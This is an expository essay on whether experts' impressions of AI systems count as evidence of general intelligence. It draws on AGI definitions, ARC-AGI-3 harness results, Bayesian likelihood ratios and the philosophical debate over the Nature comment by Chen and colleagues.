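# Whether expert impressions of an AI system's general intelligence count as evidence

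## What an expert impression is and what it is meant to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with intellectual abilities as broad as a person's. Researchers, executives and ordinary users have all claimed to recognise it, or the beginnings of it, in existing systems. Many of these claims rest at least partly on an impression, which is an overall judgement someone forms by watching or using a system rather than by scoring it. For example, a mathematician might put problems to a chatbot for a week and come away thinking that it reasons, or a programmer might watch it repair code that she had given up on. Both have learned something without measuring anything, which raises the question of how much their reports should change anyone else's mind.

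An expert impression comes from someone who works in AI or in the subject under discussion. The best-known case dates from 2023, when researchers at Microsoft declared that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, showed "sparks" of AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that the two sides of the dispute that followed largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Weighing any impression therefore requires first establishing both what the observer saw and what the observer takes it to show.

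### What the observer sees

Most of these systems are large language models. Engineers build one by adjusting the many values in a neural network, a type of computer program, until it predicts text well across an enormous collection of documents. They usually then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The model's learning foundations are its training objective, training data, network architecture and learning procedure. Users don't see these foundations, only the behaviour they produce.

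Researchers compare models mainly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for which the testers know the right outcomes and count how often the system reaches them. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress, because every system faces the same test and anyone can repeat it cheaply. He contrasts them with human review, in which judges watch a system's responses and grade them, and which he calls expensive, impossible to automate and subjective. An impression is human review without the grading. Researchers who use benchmarks still make broader judgements about intelligence. They run models through batteries of benchmarks, including MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks), and then, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes, read the results as evidence for or against "general"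 intelligence.

People always test and use a model through a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, its memory and any tools. The harness can greatly affect the results. For example, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out unaided. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor result to the official harness, which threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. When OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Somebody who chats with a commercial product is also using a model inside a harness, and forms an impression of the two combined.

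A demonstration is a performance that someone has chosen to show, usually knowing how it will turn out. People easily mistake it for a capability, which is what a system can do reliably across a stated range of tasks and conditions. A system that solves one in ten problems of a certain kind has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts, and a success shown alone looks the same as one from a system that never fails.

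The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the puzzle games, deliberately built an extreme case, a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). An observer would see flawless play, but the program could not play a game for which it had no recording. The same paper reports a less contrived result for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. On a variant of one public game, the model scored 0% with no special harness and 97.1% with a harness that outside researchers had built around a handful of other public games. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. Someone who saw only one of these runs could form a very different opinion of the model depending on which run it was.

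A system's performance can lead an observer to overestimate or underestimate its capability. GPT-5.6 Sol did play poorly under the official harness, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that the model could not learn the games.

### What the observer takes it to show

General intelligence is, loosely, the ability to handle a wide range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. This definition is too vague to settle a disagreement. Chollet reports that a 2007 survey gathered about 70 definitions of intelligence from the literature. Arguments about present systems mostly rely on three working definitions, which measure different things.

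General intelligence can be defined by the tasks a system can do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" (quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). This description doesn't specify which humans, or how well the system must do the tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for them with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. It finds that AI systems at the time lacked many core abilities despite impressive benchmark results.

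Experts who all refer to the range of human cognitive tasks can still disagree about whether current models have general intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics at the University of California San Diego, read the task definition more generously. They argued in a comment for the journal *Nature* that no individual human can do every cognitive task, so a machine need not either. Erika Johnson of the same university reports their view that general intelligence requires breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, together with strong performance within them. They conclude that current language models already have it. Hassabis disagrees about the models. In Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he names continual learning, memory and consistency as problems still to solve.

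A second definition is economic. OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Evidence for this would have to come from workplaces and show which jobs the systems do, with how much supervision, and how well compared with the people who did them before. An expert who spends an afternoon with a chatbot sees very little of this evidence.

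Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. He focuses on learning because enough training data can make a system skilled at any single task. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation measures this efficiency with puzzle games. For each level, the scorers divide the number of moves in a human baseline by the number the system needed, and square the result. If the baseline is 10 moves and the system takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. A low score may therefore mean that the system failed to finish, or that it finished after many unnecessary moves.

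GPT-5.6 Sol can count as generally intelligent under one of these definitions and not under another. According to OpenAI, the model solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about covering a network with closed loops. It also finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. Chen and his colleagues reached their verdict on earlier models, and by their standard GPT-5.6 Sol comfortably qualifies as generally intelligent. But it scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. With the improved harness it scored 38.3% on the easier public games, still below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester. Judged by how efficiently it learned those games, it fell short of the people who played them. Neither the proofs nor the games show much about whether it could outperform humans at most paid work.

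The example reflects the models available at the time. A later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels in its strongest setting with a harness suited to it, although ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* does not call it AGI. A system that fails a test in July may have a successor that passes it in September, but the definitions still differ as much as they did before.

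Aguilera Briones has tried to make the comparison systematic by testing one claim against several families of definition. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It was supported under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on psychological test profiles or skill acquisition. The result under the economic definition was inconclusive because evidence about labour was lacking. A single author chose the definitions and did the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates the problem more than it measures it. Still, it shows why "it seemed generally intelligent to me" is an incomplete report unless the listener knows which definition the system seemed to meet.

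### Who is observing

Observers also differ in what they can check. A lay user can tell whether an answer is fluent, whether it fits the question and, on everyday matters, whether it is right. On tax law or topology, a lay user mostly has to trust the answer, so it is hard for them to tell whether the system is competent or only sounds confident.

A subject expert, such as a lawyer or a mathematician, can judge a model better than a layperson can. She can find the error in a plausible proof, and she knows which problems people find hard. But she generally does not know whether the model met the problem, or something close to it, during training. Researchers call this overlap contamination when it affects a test, and it matters just as much in conversation. *A Bear Case*, an online essay sceptical of rapid AI progress, argues that people think models generalise well beyond their training data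 because people have a very poor grasp of which solutions that data contains.

The AI researcher who only uses a system is better placed to be suspicious. He knows that test questions sometimes end up in training data, that rewording a question may change the answer, and that the harness may help or hinder the system. But he may be unable to find out whether a performance has an unflattering explanation. If the developer has not published the training data, the researcher can only vary his questions and guess whether the system has seen them before.

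Another kind of expert is the researcher who knows how the system was trained. In the puzzle games, OpenAI's staff watched GPT-5.6 Sol dwell on each move and make little progress, and they admit that it did not look very bright. But they knew that the company trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning in view, so they had an obvious reason to suspect the harness, which deleted that reasoning. When they changed the harness, the score rose. Outsiders could have run the same experiment, but they would have had less reason to think of it.

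A developer may know a model's training objective, data sources and procedure and still be unable to explain how a particular ability came about. Bergen, one of the four San Diego academics, says of the field's success with these models that "we do not understand why we were successful". The people who know the most about training are also often employees with a financial stake in the verdict. Their claims may still be right, but this stake is a reason to want someone else to check them.

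These are positions a person holds in relation to a particular system, so one person can hold several. An OpenAI engineer trying out a rival's model is an AI researcher but only a user of that model. A number theorist who asks a system about contract law is a lay user, despite having a doctorate in mathematics.

### Some evidence, strong evidence, and enough to settle the matter

People who argue over expert impressions often run together three claims of very different strength.

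The weakest claim is that an impression is some evidence. This means that an expert is at least a little more likely to form it if the system is generally intelligent than if it is not. Most people who think "general intelligence" means anything would probably accept this. The claim fits the approach of Meredith Ringel Morris, whose group at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of levels of AGI. She told Scientific American, in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, that she and her colleagues chose to focus on what systems can do and not on how they do it. Anyone who denies the claim outright has to hold that the impression would arise just as readily either way. A reader persuaded by *A Bear Case* might hold this about impressions formed without knowledge of the training data. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told the same magazine that there is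 no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, which would leave nothing for an impression to be evidence of.

A much bolder claim is that an impression is strong evidence, enough to move a reasonable doubter a long way. Chen and his colleagues are the most likely to agree, since they hold that we should judge machines as we judge one another, through increasingly demanding displays of competence. But their case relies on olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving, which are scored results, and they might well want more than an expert's word. Chollet would reject the claim, because he objects to tests that leave the question to "unreliable human judges" with no clear definition or protocol. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, similarly argues that a machine's exam score need not imply the wider abilities that the same score would imply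 in a person. If she is right, it is hard to see why an unscored impression would not have the same problem.

The strongest claim is that an expert's impression is enough to settle whether a system has general intelligence. Few people would defend this explicitly, but some public statements come close. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, though Brockman did not say that anyone else should accept his view. Chollet and Mitchell would reject the strongest claim for the same reasons they doubt the weaker one. Aguilera Briones would reject it for a different reason, which is that people who define general intelligence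 differently may still disagree after they have all the evidence about what a system can do.

Even if an expert's week with a chatbot does not prove that the chatbot is generally intelligent, it may still provide some evidence. Showing that it does provide some evidence is not enough to establish that the chatbot is generally intelligent.

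## When an impression counts as evidence: the argument from probability

Suppose an expert tries a chatbot and is impressed. The strength of her impression as evidence depends on two probabilities: the chance that she would be impressed if the chatbot is generally intelligent, and the chance that she would be impressed if it is not. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, her impression is not evidence, however sincere and well qualified she is. The further the ratio is above 1, the more her impression should increase someone else's confidence that the chatbot is generally intelligent.

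Even if the chatbot did just what a generally intelligent system would do, a defender of the impression still needs to ask how often a system without general intelligence would have done the same. This second probability is easy to overlook.

### What one impression is worth

Bayes' rule is the theorem that governs how far a probability should move when new evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

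posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are those before the observation, and the posterior odds are those after it.

The following example uses invented figures. A listener thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system is generally intelligent. An informed observer then tells him that the system impressed her. She knows roughly what it met in training and avoids questions it could answer from memory. She has a 90% chance of being impressed if the system is generally intelligent and a 30% chance if it is not, so her likelihood ratio is 3. The listener's odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. For a lay observer, the chances of being impressed are 90% and 80%, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.125, and a report that he was impressed would raise the listener's original estimate to about 11%.

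| Observer | Chance of being impressed if the system is generally intelligent | Chance if it is not | Listener's probability after an impressed report | Listener's probability after an unimpressed report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% | 1.6% |
| Lay | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11% | 5.3% |

The two observers are equally good at recognising general intelligence when it is present. The informed observer's report is stronger evidence only because she is harder to impress when it is absent. The last column also shows that the lay observer's disappointment would be stronger evidence than his enthusiasm is, since almost everything impresses him.

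To raise this listener's probability from 10% to 95%, a single impression would need a likelihood ratio of 171, much higher than either of these. An observer with a 0.9 chance of recognising general intelligence could then be wrongly impressed in only about one of every 190 trials of systems that lack it.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for real observers. The chance of being impressed without good reason is easier to estimate, because nearly everyone agrees that some past systems were not generally intelligent. For example, the chatbot ELIZA was already fooling people in 1964, as the blogger Scott Alexander recalls in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024). Estimating the other probability directly would require a machine that everyone agrees is generally intelligent, and there isn't one.

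### What agreement adds

If several observers are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Ten informed observers who are all impressed have a combined ratio of 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049, which would raise the listener's probability from 10% to above 99.9%. Weak evidence also accumulates, but much more slowly. Ten independent lay observers who are all impressed have a combined ratio of about 3.2, slightly more than that of one informed observer.

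Observers' impressions are independent in the sense needed here if, given that the system is not generally intelligent, one observer's being impressed does not make the next any more likely to be impressed, and the same holds given that it is. The impressions of ten people who watch the same demonstration are far from independent. If the demonstration would impress either all of them or none, the chance that a system without general intelligence impresses all ten is still 0.3 and the combined ratio is still 3, so the other nine impressions add no evidence to the first.

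Observers who have never met can also share a source of error. Suppose that, if the system lacks general intelligence, there is a 20% chance that it has trained on the kinds of problem experts like to pose and so would impress every one of them. Then no number of impressed experts can have a combined ratio above 1/0.2, or 5, and the listener's probability that the system has general intelligence can't rise above 36%. The only way to raise that limit is to find out whether the shared explanation is true, for instance by asking the system a different kind of question. *Process vs. Product*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new, describes one such shared cause. It argues that people tend to ask the model generic, shallow questions, which are the kind it can best answer from its stored patterns.

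The listener also needs to hear from the people who were not impressed. If seven of ten independent informed observers are impressed and three are not, the combined ratio is about 6.4 and the probability is 41%. A listener who heard only from the seven and treated them as the whole group would calculate 99.6%.

The same problem arises with forecasts. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who doubts that AGI is likely to arrive soon, notes that the people he talks to expect it soon for a wide variety of reasons. This might mean that the conclusion has many independent supports, but he lists other explanations. One, which he says is true, is that he talks to a heavily selected group. Another is that people reach the conclusion for some other reason and rationalise it afterwards. He also worries about deference, when people adopt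 a view because others seem to hold it, and about information cascades, in which each convert helps to persuade the next.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a long written debate with Benson-Tilsen, the AI researcher Abram Demski says that his forecasts have depended heavily on whom he talked to last. After conversations with Benson-Tilsen, his median estimate for the arrival of superintelligence is decades away. After conversations with Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects it much sooner, it is less than ten years away. Someone who polled Kokotajlo and Demski soon after they had talked would partly be counting Kokotajlo twice. These are forecasts, not impressions of a particular system, but there is no obvious reason why impressions would be less influenced by other people's views.

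### Undercutting an impression

A critic can weaken an impression as evidence, without offering any evidence that the system lacks general intelligence, by showing that the impression would probably have arisen anyway. This is called undercutting, and it raises the denominator of the ratio. Suppose the informed observer learns that her cleverest questions, with answers, were on a website that the model trained on. Her chance of being impressed by a system without general intelligence was then perhaps 0.85 rather than 0.3. The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.06, and the listener's probability that the system has general intelligence returns to just above 10%. He has no reason to go lower, because the fact that a test was too easy does not show that the system would have failed a harder one.

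A more spectacular performance can be weaker evidence. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) gives the example of an A/B test, where a company shows two versions of a product to different users. A measured improvement of 2%, give or take 1%, is persuasive, but an improvement of 50% with the same margin probably means that someone set up the experiment wrong. Its explanation is that very large errors are more common than very large real effects, so beyond some point a better result is worse news. Similarly, a language model's proof with a clumsy step in the middle may be better evidence of reasoning than one that matches the published version line by line. The program that replayed human moves in the ARC-AGI-3 games is an extreme case.

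### The missing update

Benson-Tilsen's most important argument about impressions undercuts those of nearly everyone. People see a language model do something impressive and conclude, rightly in his view, that its makers have built something surprisingly general. He argues that they should also conclude that the behaviour takes less general intelligence than they had thought, and he calls their failure to do so the "missing update". He separately describes a "broken inference", in which people see what a model says about a subject and infer that it has the understanding a person who said it would have.

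Invented figures can again show the size of the effect. Suppose that before language models existed, an observer thought that a generally intelligent system would hold a fluent conversation on any subject with probability 0.9, and that a system without general intelligence would do so with probability 0.05. The ratio of these probabilities is 18, so a fluent conversation raises her probability that a system is generally intelligent from 10% to 67%. If she later decides that systems without general intelligence are quite capable of such conversations, and raises the 0.05 to 0.6, the ratio falls to 1.5, and the same conversation raises her probability only from 10% to 14%.

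She can't replace 0.05 with 0.6 merely because the conversation took place, since that would let her explain away any evidence she disliked. But suppose she was unsure from the start how hard fluent conversation is. She gave a 1 in 12 chance that it is easy, meaning that a system without general intelligence would manage it with probability 0.6, and an 11 in 12 chance that such a system could never manage it. Her overall probability that a system without general intelligence would manage it is then 0.6/12, or 0.05, as before. A generally intelligent system manages it with probability 0.9 either way.

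When she sees the fluent conversation, her probability that the system is generally intelligent rises to 67%. Her probability that fluent conversation is easy also rises, from 8% to 39%. This second rise is the missing update in its strict form, and it follows from the conversation alone. Her probability that the system is generally intelligent falls to 14% only if she then learns from other evidence that fluent conversation really is easy.

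Benson-Tilsen thinks there is plenty of evidence against the models' general intelligence. In the 2025 debate, he points to their poor performance on truly new or creative tasks and the enormous amount of data they need. He also argues that a person who could do everything the models can already do would manage many new tasks that the models fail. Demski agrees with all of this as a description of the models at the time, but doubts that the weaknesses are fundamental. *Process vs. Product* independently reaches the same conclusion as Benson-Tilsen, arguing that the models' successes are as much evidence that the tasks are shallow as that the models are deep.

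People have made this kind of update several times in the history of AI. Alexander recounts that scientists in the 1970s sometimes suggested that a machine able to beat people at chess would be truly intelligent. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and people concluded that chess had been a poor test. In the 2010s, some researchers said that a machine would be truly intelligent if it could solve Winograd schemas, sentences in which one has to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Language models then solved those too, and few people now see the ability to interpret pronouns as central to thought.

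Alexander offers three explanations for the pattern. Intelligence may be unexpectedly easy to imitate, people may be too vain to grant it to a machine, or it may always turn out to consist of parts that do not look intelligent. He has some sympathy with all three but suspects that the last is closest to the truth. Only the first clearly justifies people in not raising their estimate of the machine's intelligence. If the second is right, they have been raising their estimate of how likely the behaviour is without general intelligence because they disliked the conclusion. Demski has a similar worry about Benson-Tilsen's emphasis on creativity, since people may be tempted to keep redefining creativity as whatever AI cannot do yet. An observer can guard against this by saying beforehand which behaviour would impress her and how likely she thinks it is without general intelligence. She may still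 revise that probability later, but she would have to explain why.

### Demski's reply

Demski partly accepts the missing update. He had expected a machine this good at conversation to have much more "actual understanding", and was surprised that the models did not. But he divides his forecasts between two responses to this surprise. The first is that fluent conversation needs less general intelligence than he had thought, and the rest of general intelligence may be a long way off. The second is that there is no missing update, because people were right to expect understanding and the other abilities to accompany fluent speech, and were wrong only to expect everything to arrive at once. He compares current models to the first aeroplanes and cars, which also needed improvement when they first appeared.

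This reply supports forecasts about later systems more than it supports treating impressions of current ones as evidence. Even if the remaining abilities will come, a system that converses well today may not have them yet, and the probability of fluent conversation without general intelligence is still well above 0.05. An expert impressed by such a system may have learned something about its successors but rather little about whether this one is generally intelligent.

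The debate then turned to whether steady improvement is itself a reason to expect the remaining progress. Demski compares the improvement to water rising behind a dam. The water was an inch deep for a long time and is now several feet deep, so it seems reasonable to worry that it will soon come over the top. Benson-Tilsen answers that the water rose because another dam upstream had just opened, and that dam is now fully open. He means that the recent progress comes from distilling a great mass of human writing, a source that cannot be tapped any further. In his view the rise is alarming, but its cause is known and running out, so one cannot simply extrapolate from it. He also argues, though he is unsure of this reasoning, that if models keep doing more of what existing human knowledge makes possible, each new success is not further evidence that they can go beyond that knowledge.

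The argument seems right as far as it goes. When ten successes share an explanation, the tenth adds little evidence to the first, just as a tenth observer of the same demonstration would. But Demski does not accept that the source of these successes is nearly exhausted. He also suggests that the capabilities already gained might lead to another round of progress, because a model that only combined existing human ideas could still speed up AI research a great deal. Even so, the exchange led him to lower his probability of an intelligence explosion (a runaway process of AI improving AI) before 2030 from about 50% to about 30%.

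Later models offer a test of the two views. If Demski's second scenario is right, the missing abilities should keep turning up in successors built along broadly similar lines. One example already existed when he wrote. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* had asked whether language models might be incapable of fully general reasoning, given how badly they did at planning, scheduling and unfamiliar visual puzzles. An update four months later reported that o1-preview, an OpenAI model, did much better on a block-stacking puzzle, including a disguised version, and treated this as a significant reason to think that such models can reason generally. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which its predecessor had played badly, are a more recent case.

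Benson-Tilsen would probably be less impressed by either. He argues that benchmarks favour short tasks with a clear measure of success, which makes them poor indicators of general intelligence. He listed things that language models probably would not do within a few years, including doing insightful science on their own and inventing many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as human ones. If OpenAI is right that GPT-5.6 Sol settled long-standing open problems, that is closer to his list than anything models had done when he wrote it. But proving someone else's conjecture is not the same as inventing the concepts in it. The evidence so far makes Demski's scenario look stronger than it did in 2025, but it does not refute Benson-Tilsen's by the test he set.

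### Impressions that one could have predicted

In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a different difficulty. When a company releases a much better model, people try it and are impressed, and many who had not worried about a catastrophe from AI become much more worried. This makes sense if the model is better than they expected, but if they already expected a model about this good, their earlier level of worry should have taken that into account. Carlsmith is writing about the probability of catastrophe, but the argument applies equally to the probability that a system is generally intelligent.

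The underlying principle is that a consistent reasoner's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Before the informed observer in the earlier example tries the system, the chance that she will be impressed is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 36%. Her probability will rise to 25% if she is impressed and fall to 1.6% if she is not. The weighted average is 10%, her starting probability.

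Carlsmith adds that the direction of a change can be predictable. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open a newspaper that will report the result, should think she will probably become slightly more confident. The 1% chance that her confidence will fall to zero offsets this likely gain, so she cannot consistently expect to become more confident on average. It follows that nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that her probability will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold.

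An impression that an observer expected can raise her probability that a model is generally intelligent only slightly. Her probability afterwards can be no higher than her probability beforehand divided by how likely she thought the impression was. If she starts at 10% and is 95% sure that a new model will impress her, she can go no higher than about 10.5% when it does. The same reasoning applies to anyone who hears her report and was equally sure what it would be.

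Carlsmith's example uses GPT-6, which was hypothetical at the time. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not, so her overall figure today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But GPT-6 is far away and hard to take seriously. Thinking about it in the abstract, she puts the chance of catastrophe if it is scary smart at only 20%, which makes her overall figure 18%. Then GPT-6 arrives, it is as smart as she expected, and she jumps to 50%. In principle, someone could make money from her by buying bets at her earlier prices.

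He admits to having such reactions himself. In April 2023, he opened a paper about 25 artificial characters living in a world like that of the video game *The Sims*, and felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. But a year earlier, he would have said that someone was very likely to build such a thing. He learned almost nothing new from the paper that bore on the question, and its cute picture seems to have caused much of his reaction.

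Alexander applies similar reasoning to disasters and scandals in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024). He imagines someone who thinks the chance of a laboratory leak causing a pandemic is equally likely to be 33% or 10% per decade. Proof that COVID came from a laboratory should raise her estimate for the next decade only from about 21% to 27.5%. If a 27.5% risk would justify a ban on dangerous research, the 21% risk probably did too.

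### When seeing corrects the earlier estimate

The obvious objection is that people often reason inconsistently and start from bad estimates. An expert who said 1% last year may never have thought hard about what a capable model would be like. When she uses one and moves to 20%, the principle shows that her two figures are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong.

Carlsmith accepts this, and it has happened to him. In 2021, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the systems did arrive. When he imagined actually facing such systems, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. He soon more than doubled his estimate, and he doubts that new evidence accounts for the change. In such cases, he advises saying "oops"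 and adopting the better estimate, without lowering it to be consistent with the old one.

He generally trusts people who have seen something up close. A soldier knows better than a journalist what a casualty is, even if the journalist has the right figures. But he recognises that closeness can also distort judgment. Someone who is afraid of flying will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but she should not raise her estimate beforehand for that reason.

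A more technical reason to allow for corrections is that revising beliefs in small steps assumes the correct hypothesis is already among those being considered, as *update more slowly* points out. An expert who has only thought of language models as either parrots or minds has no sensible probability for their being neither, and she may discover that possibility by using one. Alexander makes a similar exception for events that reveal a flaw in one's earlier model of the world.

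The objection therefore refutes any rule that people should never revise their beliefs after a predictable impression. But it doesn't show that every such revision is reasonable, and it helps to ask whether the observer can identify what she had got wrong. Suppose a mathematician believed that a model could only repeat published arguments, and it then finds a gap in a proof she has shown to nobody. She can say which belief has changed and why. If an observer can report only that the model now feels real to her, she may have corrected a failure of imagination, or she may be like the nervous passenger.

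The distinction matters even more to the people she tells. If she had underestimated the model through lack of imagination, her change of mind corrects her own earlier mistake. A listener who had already expected a model this good, and had thought properly about what it would imply, has no such mistake to correct.

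## Whether behaviour alone can show general intelligence

An observer who tries out a system can judge it only by its behaviour. If behaviour can establish general intelligence, enough conversations and tasks will show whether the system has it. But if general intelligence also depends on how a system produces its behaviour, two systems could behave identically while only one was generally intelligent, and the observer could not tell which one she had, however long she watched.

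The mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known proposal for judging machines by what they do. In 1950 he suggested replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. Turing may not have meant this as a test of general intelligence. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out that Turing's paper uses the word "intelligence" only once outside its title. Many later writers have treated the game as such a test anyway. Whether they were right matters now that language models can pass as human in conversation.

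The main argument for trusting behaviour is that we already judge other people's intelligence by it, without looking inside their heads. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* connects Turing's game with the old problem of how anyone knows that other people have minds. It considers a harder version of the game, in which a machine must also match what people can do with their bodies, and concludes that even passing this test could not guarantee that the machine has a mind. But someone could accept that conclusion and still hold that intelligence, unlike having a mind, is only a matter of what a system can do.

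### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to language models in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. They start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they reason from clear cases. As Daily Nous reports, they say that people have general intelligence and that a pocket calculator lacks it, although it beats everyone at arithmetic. They also consider imaginary cases, such as aliens and oracles.

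From these cases, Johnson concludes that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking, or superhuman ability. Johnson rejects the demand for humanlike thinking because the human brain is only one kind of cognitive architecture.

They then sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier covers gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judge that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and they do not require the third, because very few people reach it. In their view, no single test is decisive but the evidence accumulates, and we credit individual people with general intelligence on much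 less evidence.

Much of the comment answers objections, often by describing someone who has the supposed defect but whom we would still call intelligent. Critics say that models hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods. The four reply that people have false memories and cognitive biases. To the objection that models have no bodies, they reply that we would credit an alien who spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. They compare a model that forms no goals of its own to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately when asked and otherwise does nothing. Models need far more examples than children do, but they argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who took a single year. To the objection that models lack an internal representation of the world, they reply that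 having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.

Their conclusion is a comparison. In Chen's words to Johnson, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

### What the critics dispute

Several philosophers replied that the comment changes its standard partway through. Daniel Story, writing on Daily Nous, notes that it defines general intelligence by human cognitive tasks and then dismisses the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, the alien on the radio fails at least part of the definition, however clever it is. The word "almost" in the definition allows for some failures, but the definition does not specify how many tasks a system may fail, or which ones. Will Conner adds that the alien and the brain in a vat, another of the comment's examples,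 show only that we would call such beings intelligent, which may not be the same as calling them generally intelligent.

Conner also finds the oracle unconvincing. He says it is at least plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them flexibly. Anyone who believes this will deny that the oracle is generally intelligent, so the example cannot change their mind. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, makes a related complaint that the four slip from talking about general intelligence to talking about AGI, although its main objection is to the question itself.

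Other critics dispute the comparison between models and people. In the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one reader objects that models have data, memory and energy that no human has. He likens the comparison to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, measuring its path against a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. The chess example rebuts this objection only if general intelligence depends on the level a system reaches and not on the resources it needed to get there. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so by his definition the player who needed ten years is less intelligent.

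The reply about hallucination has a weakness that matters more for judging impressions. A commenter on Daily Nous observes that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge is thin, and that her mistakes would probably be concentrated there. He thinks the errors of language models are completely unpredictable, which is surely too strong. But people do rely on the human pattern he describes. An examiner who hears a candidate handle three hard questions well will usually trust her with the easy ones. If a system's mistakes do not follow that pattern, the examiner can infer much less about its other answers from the same three.

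In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that human minds are more of a black box than language models. We do not fully know how human minds work, and we have no rival explanation for intelligent human behaviour. Engineers designed language models to predict tokens (words or pieces of words), and he thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do. On his view, establishing general intelligence would require behaviour that the mechanism could not fully explain.

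Vannacci is right about the asymmetry, but his test is too strict. Any machine's behaviour follows from its mechanism, including a generally intelligent machine's. His test would therefore exclude every machine whose workings somebody understood, even though he says AGI is possible in principle. Knowing that engineers trained a model to predict text also doesn't show what the model had to learn to predict it well.

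The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes better use of the same asymmetry in his comments on Daily Nous. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but the same glance should convince her less if she learns that many people have been making imitation fruit. Likewise, when a person talks intelligently, we know that an unaided human brain produced the words in roughly the way our own brains do, and we know that a chatbot came about very differently. It is a proper use of that knowledge to ask for more evidence from the chatbot, although the *Nature* comment suggests that doing so is prejudice.

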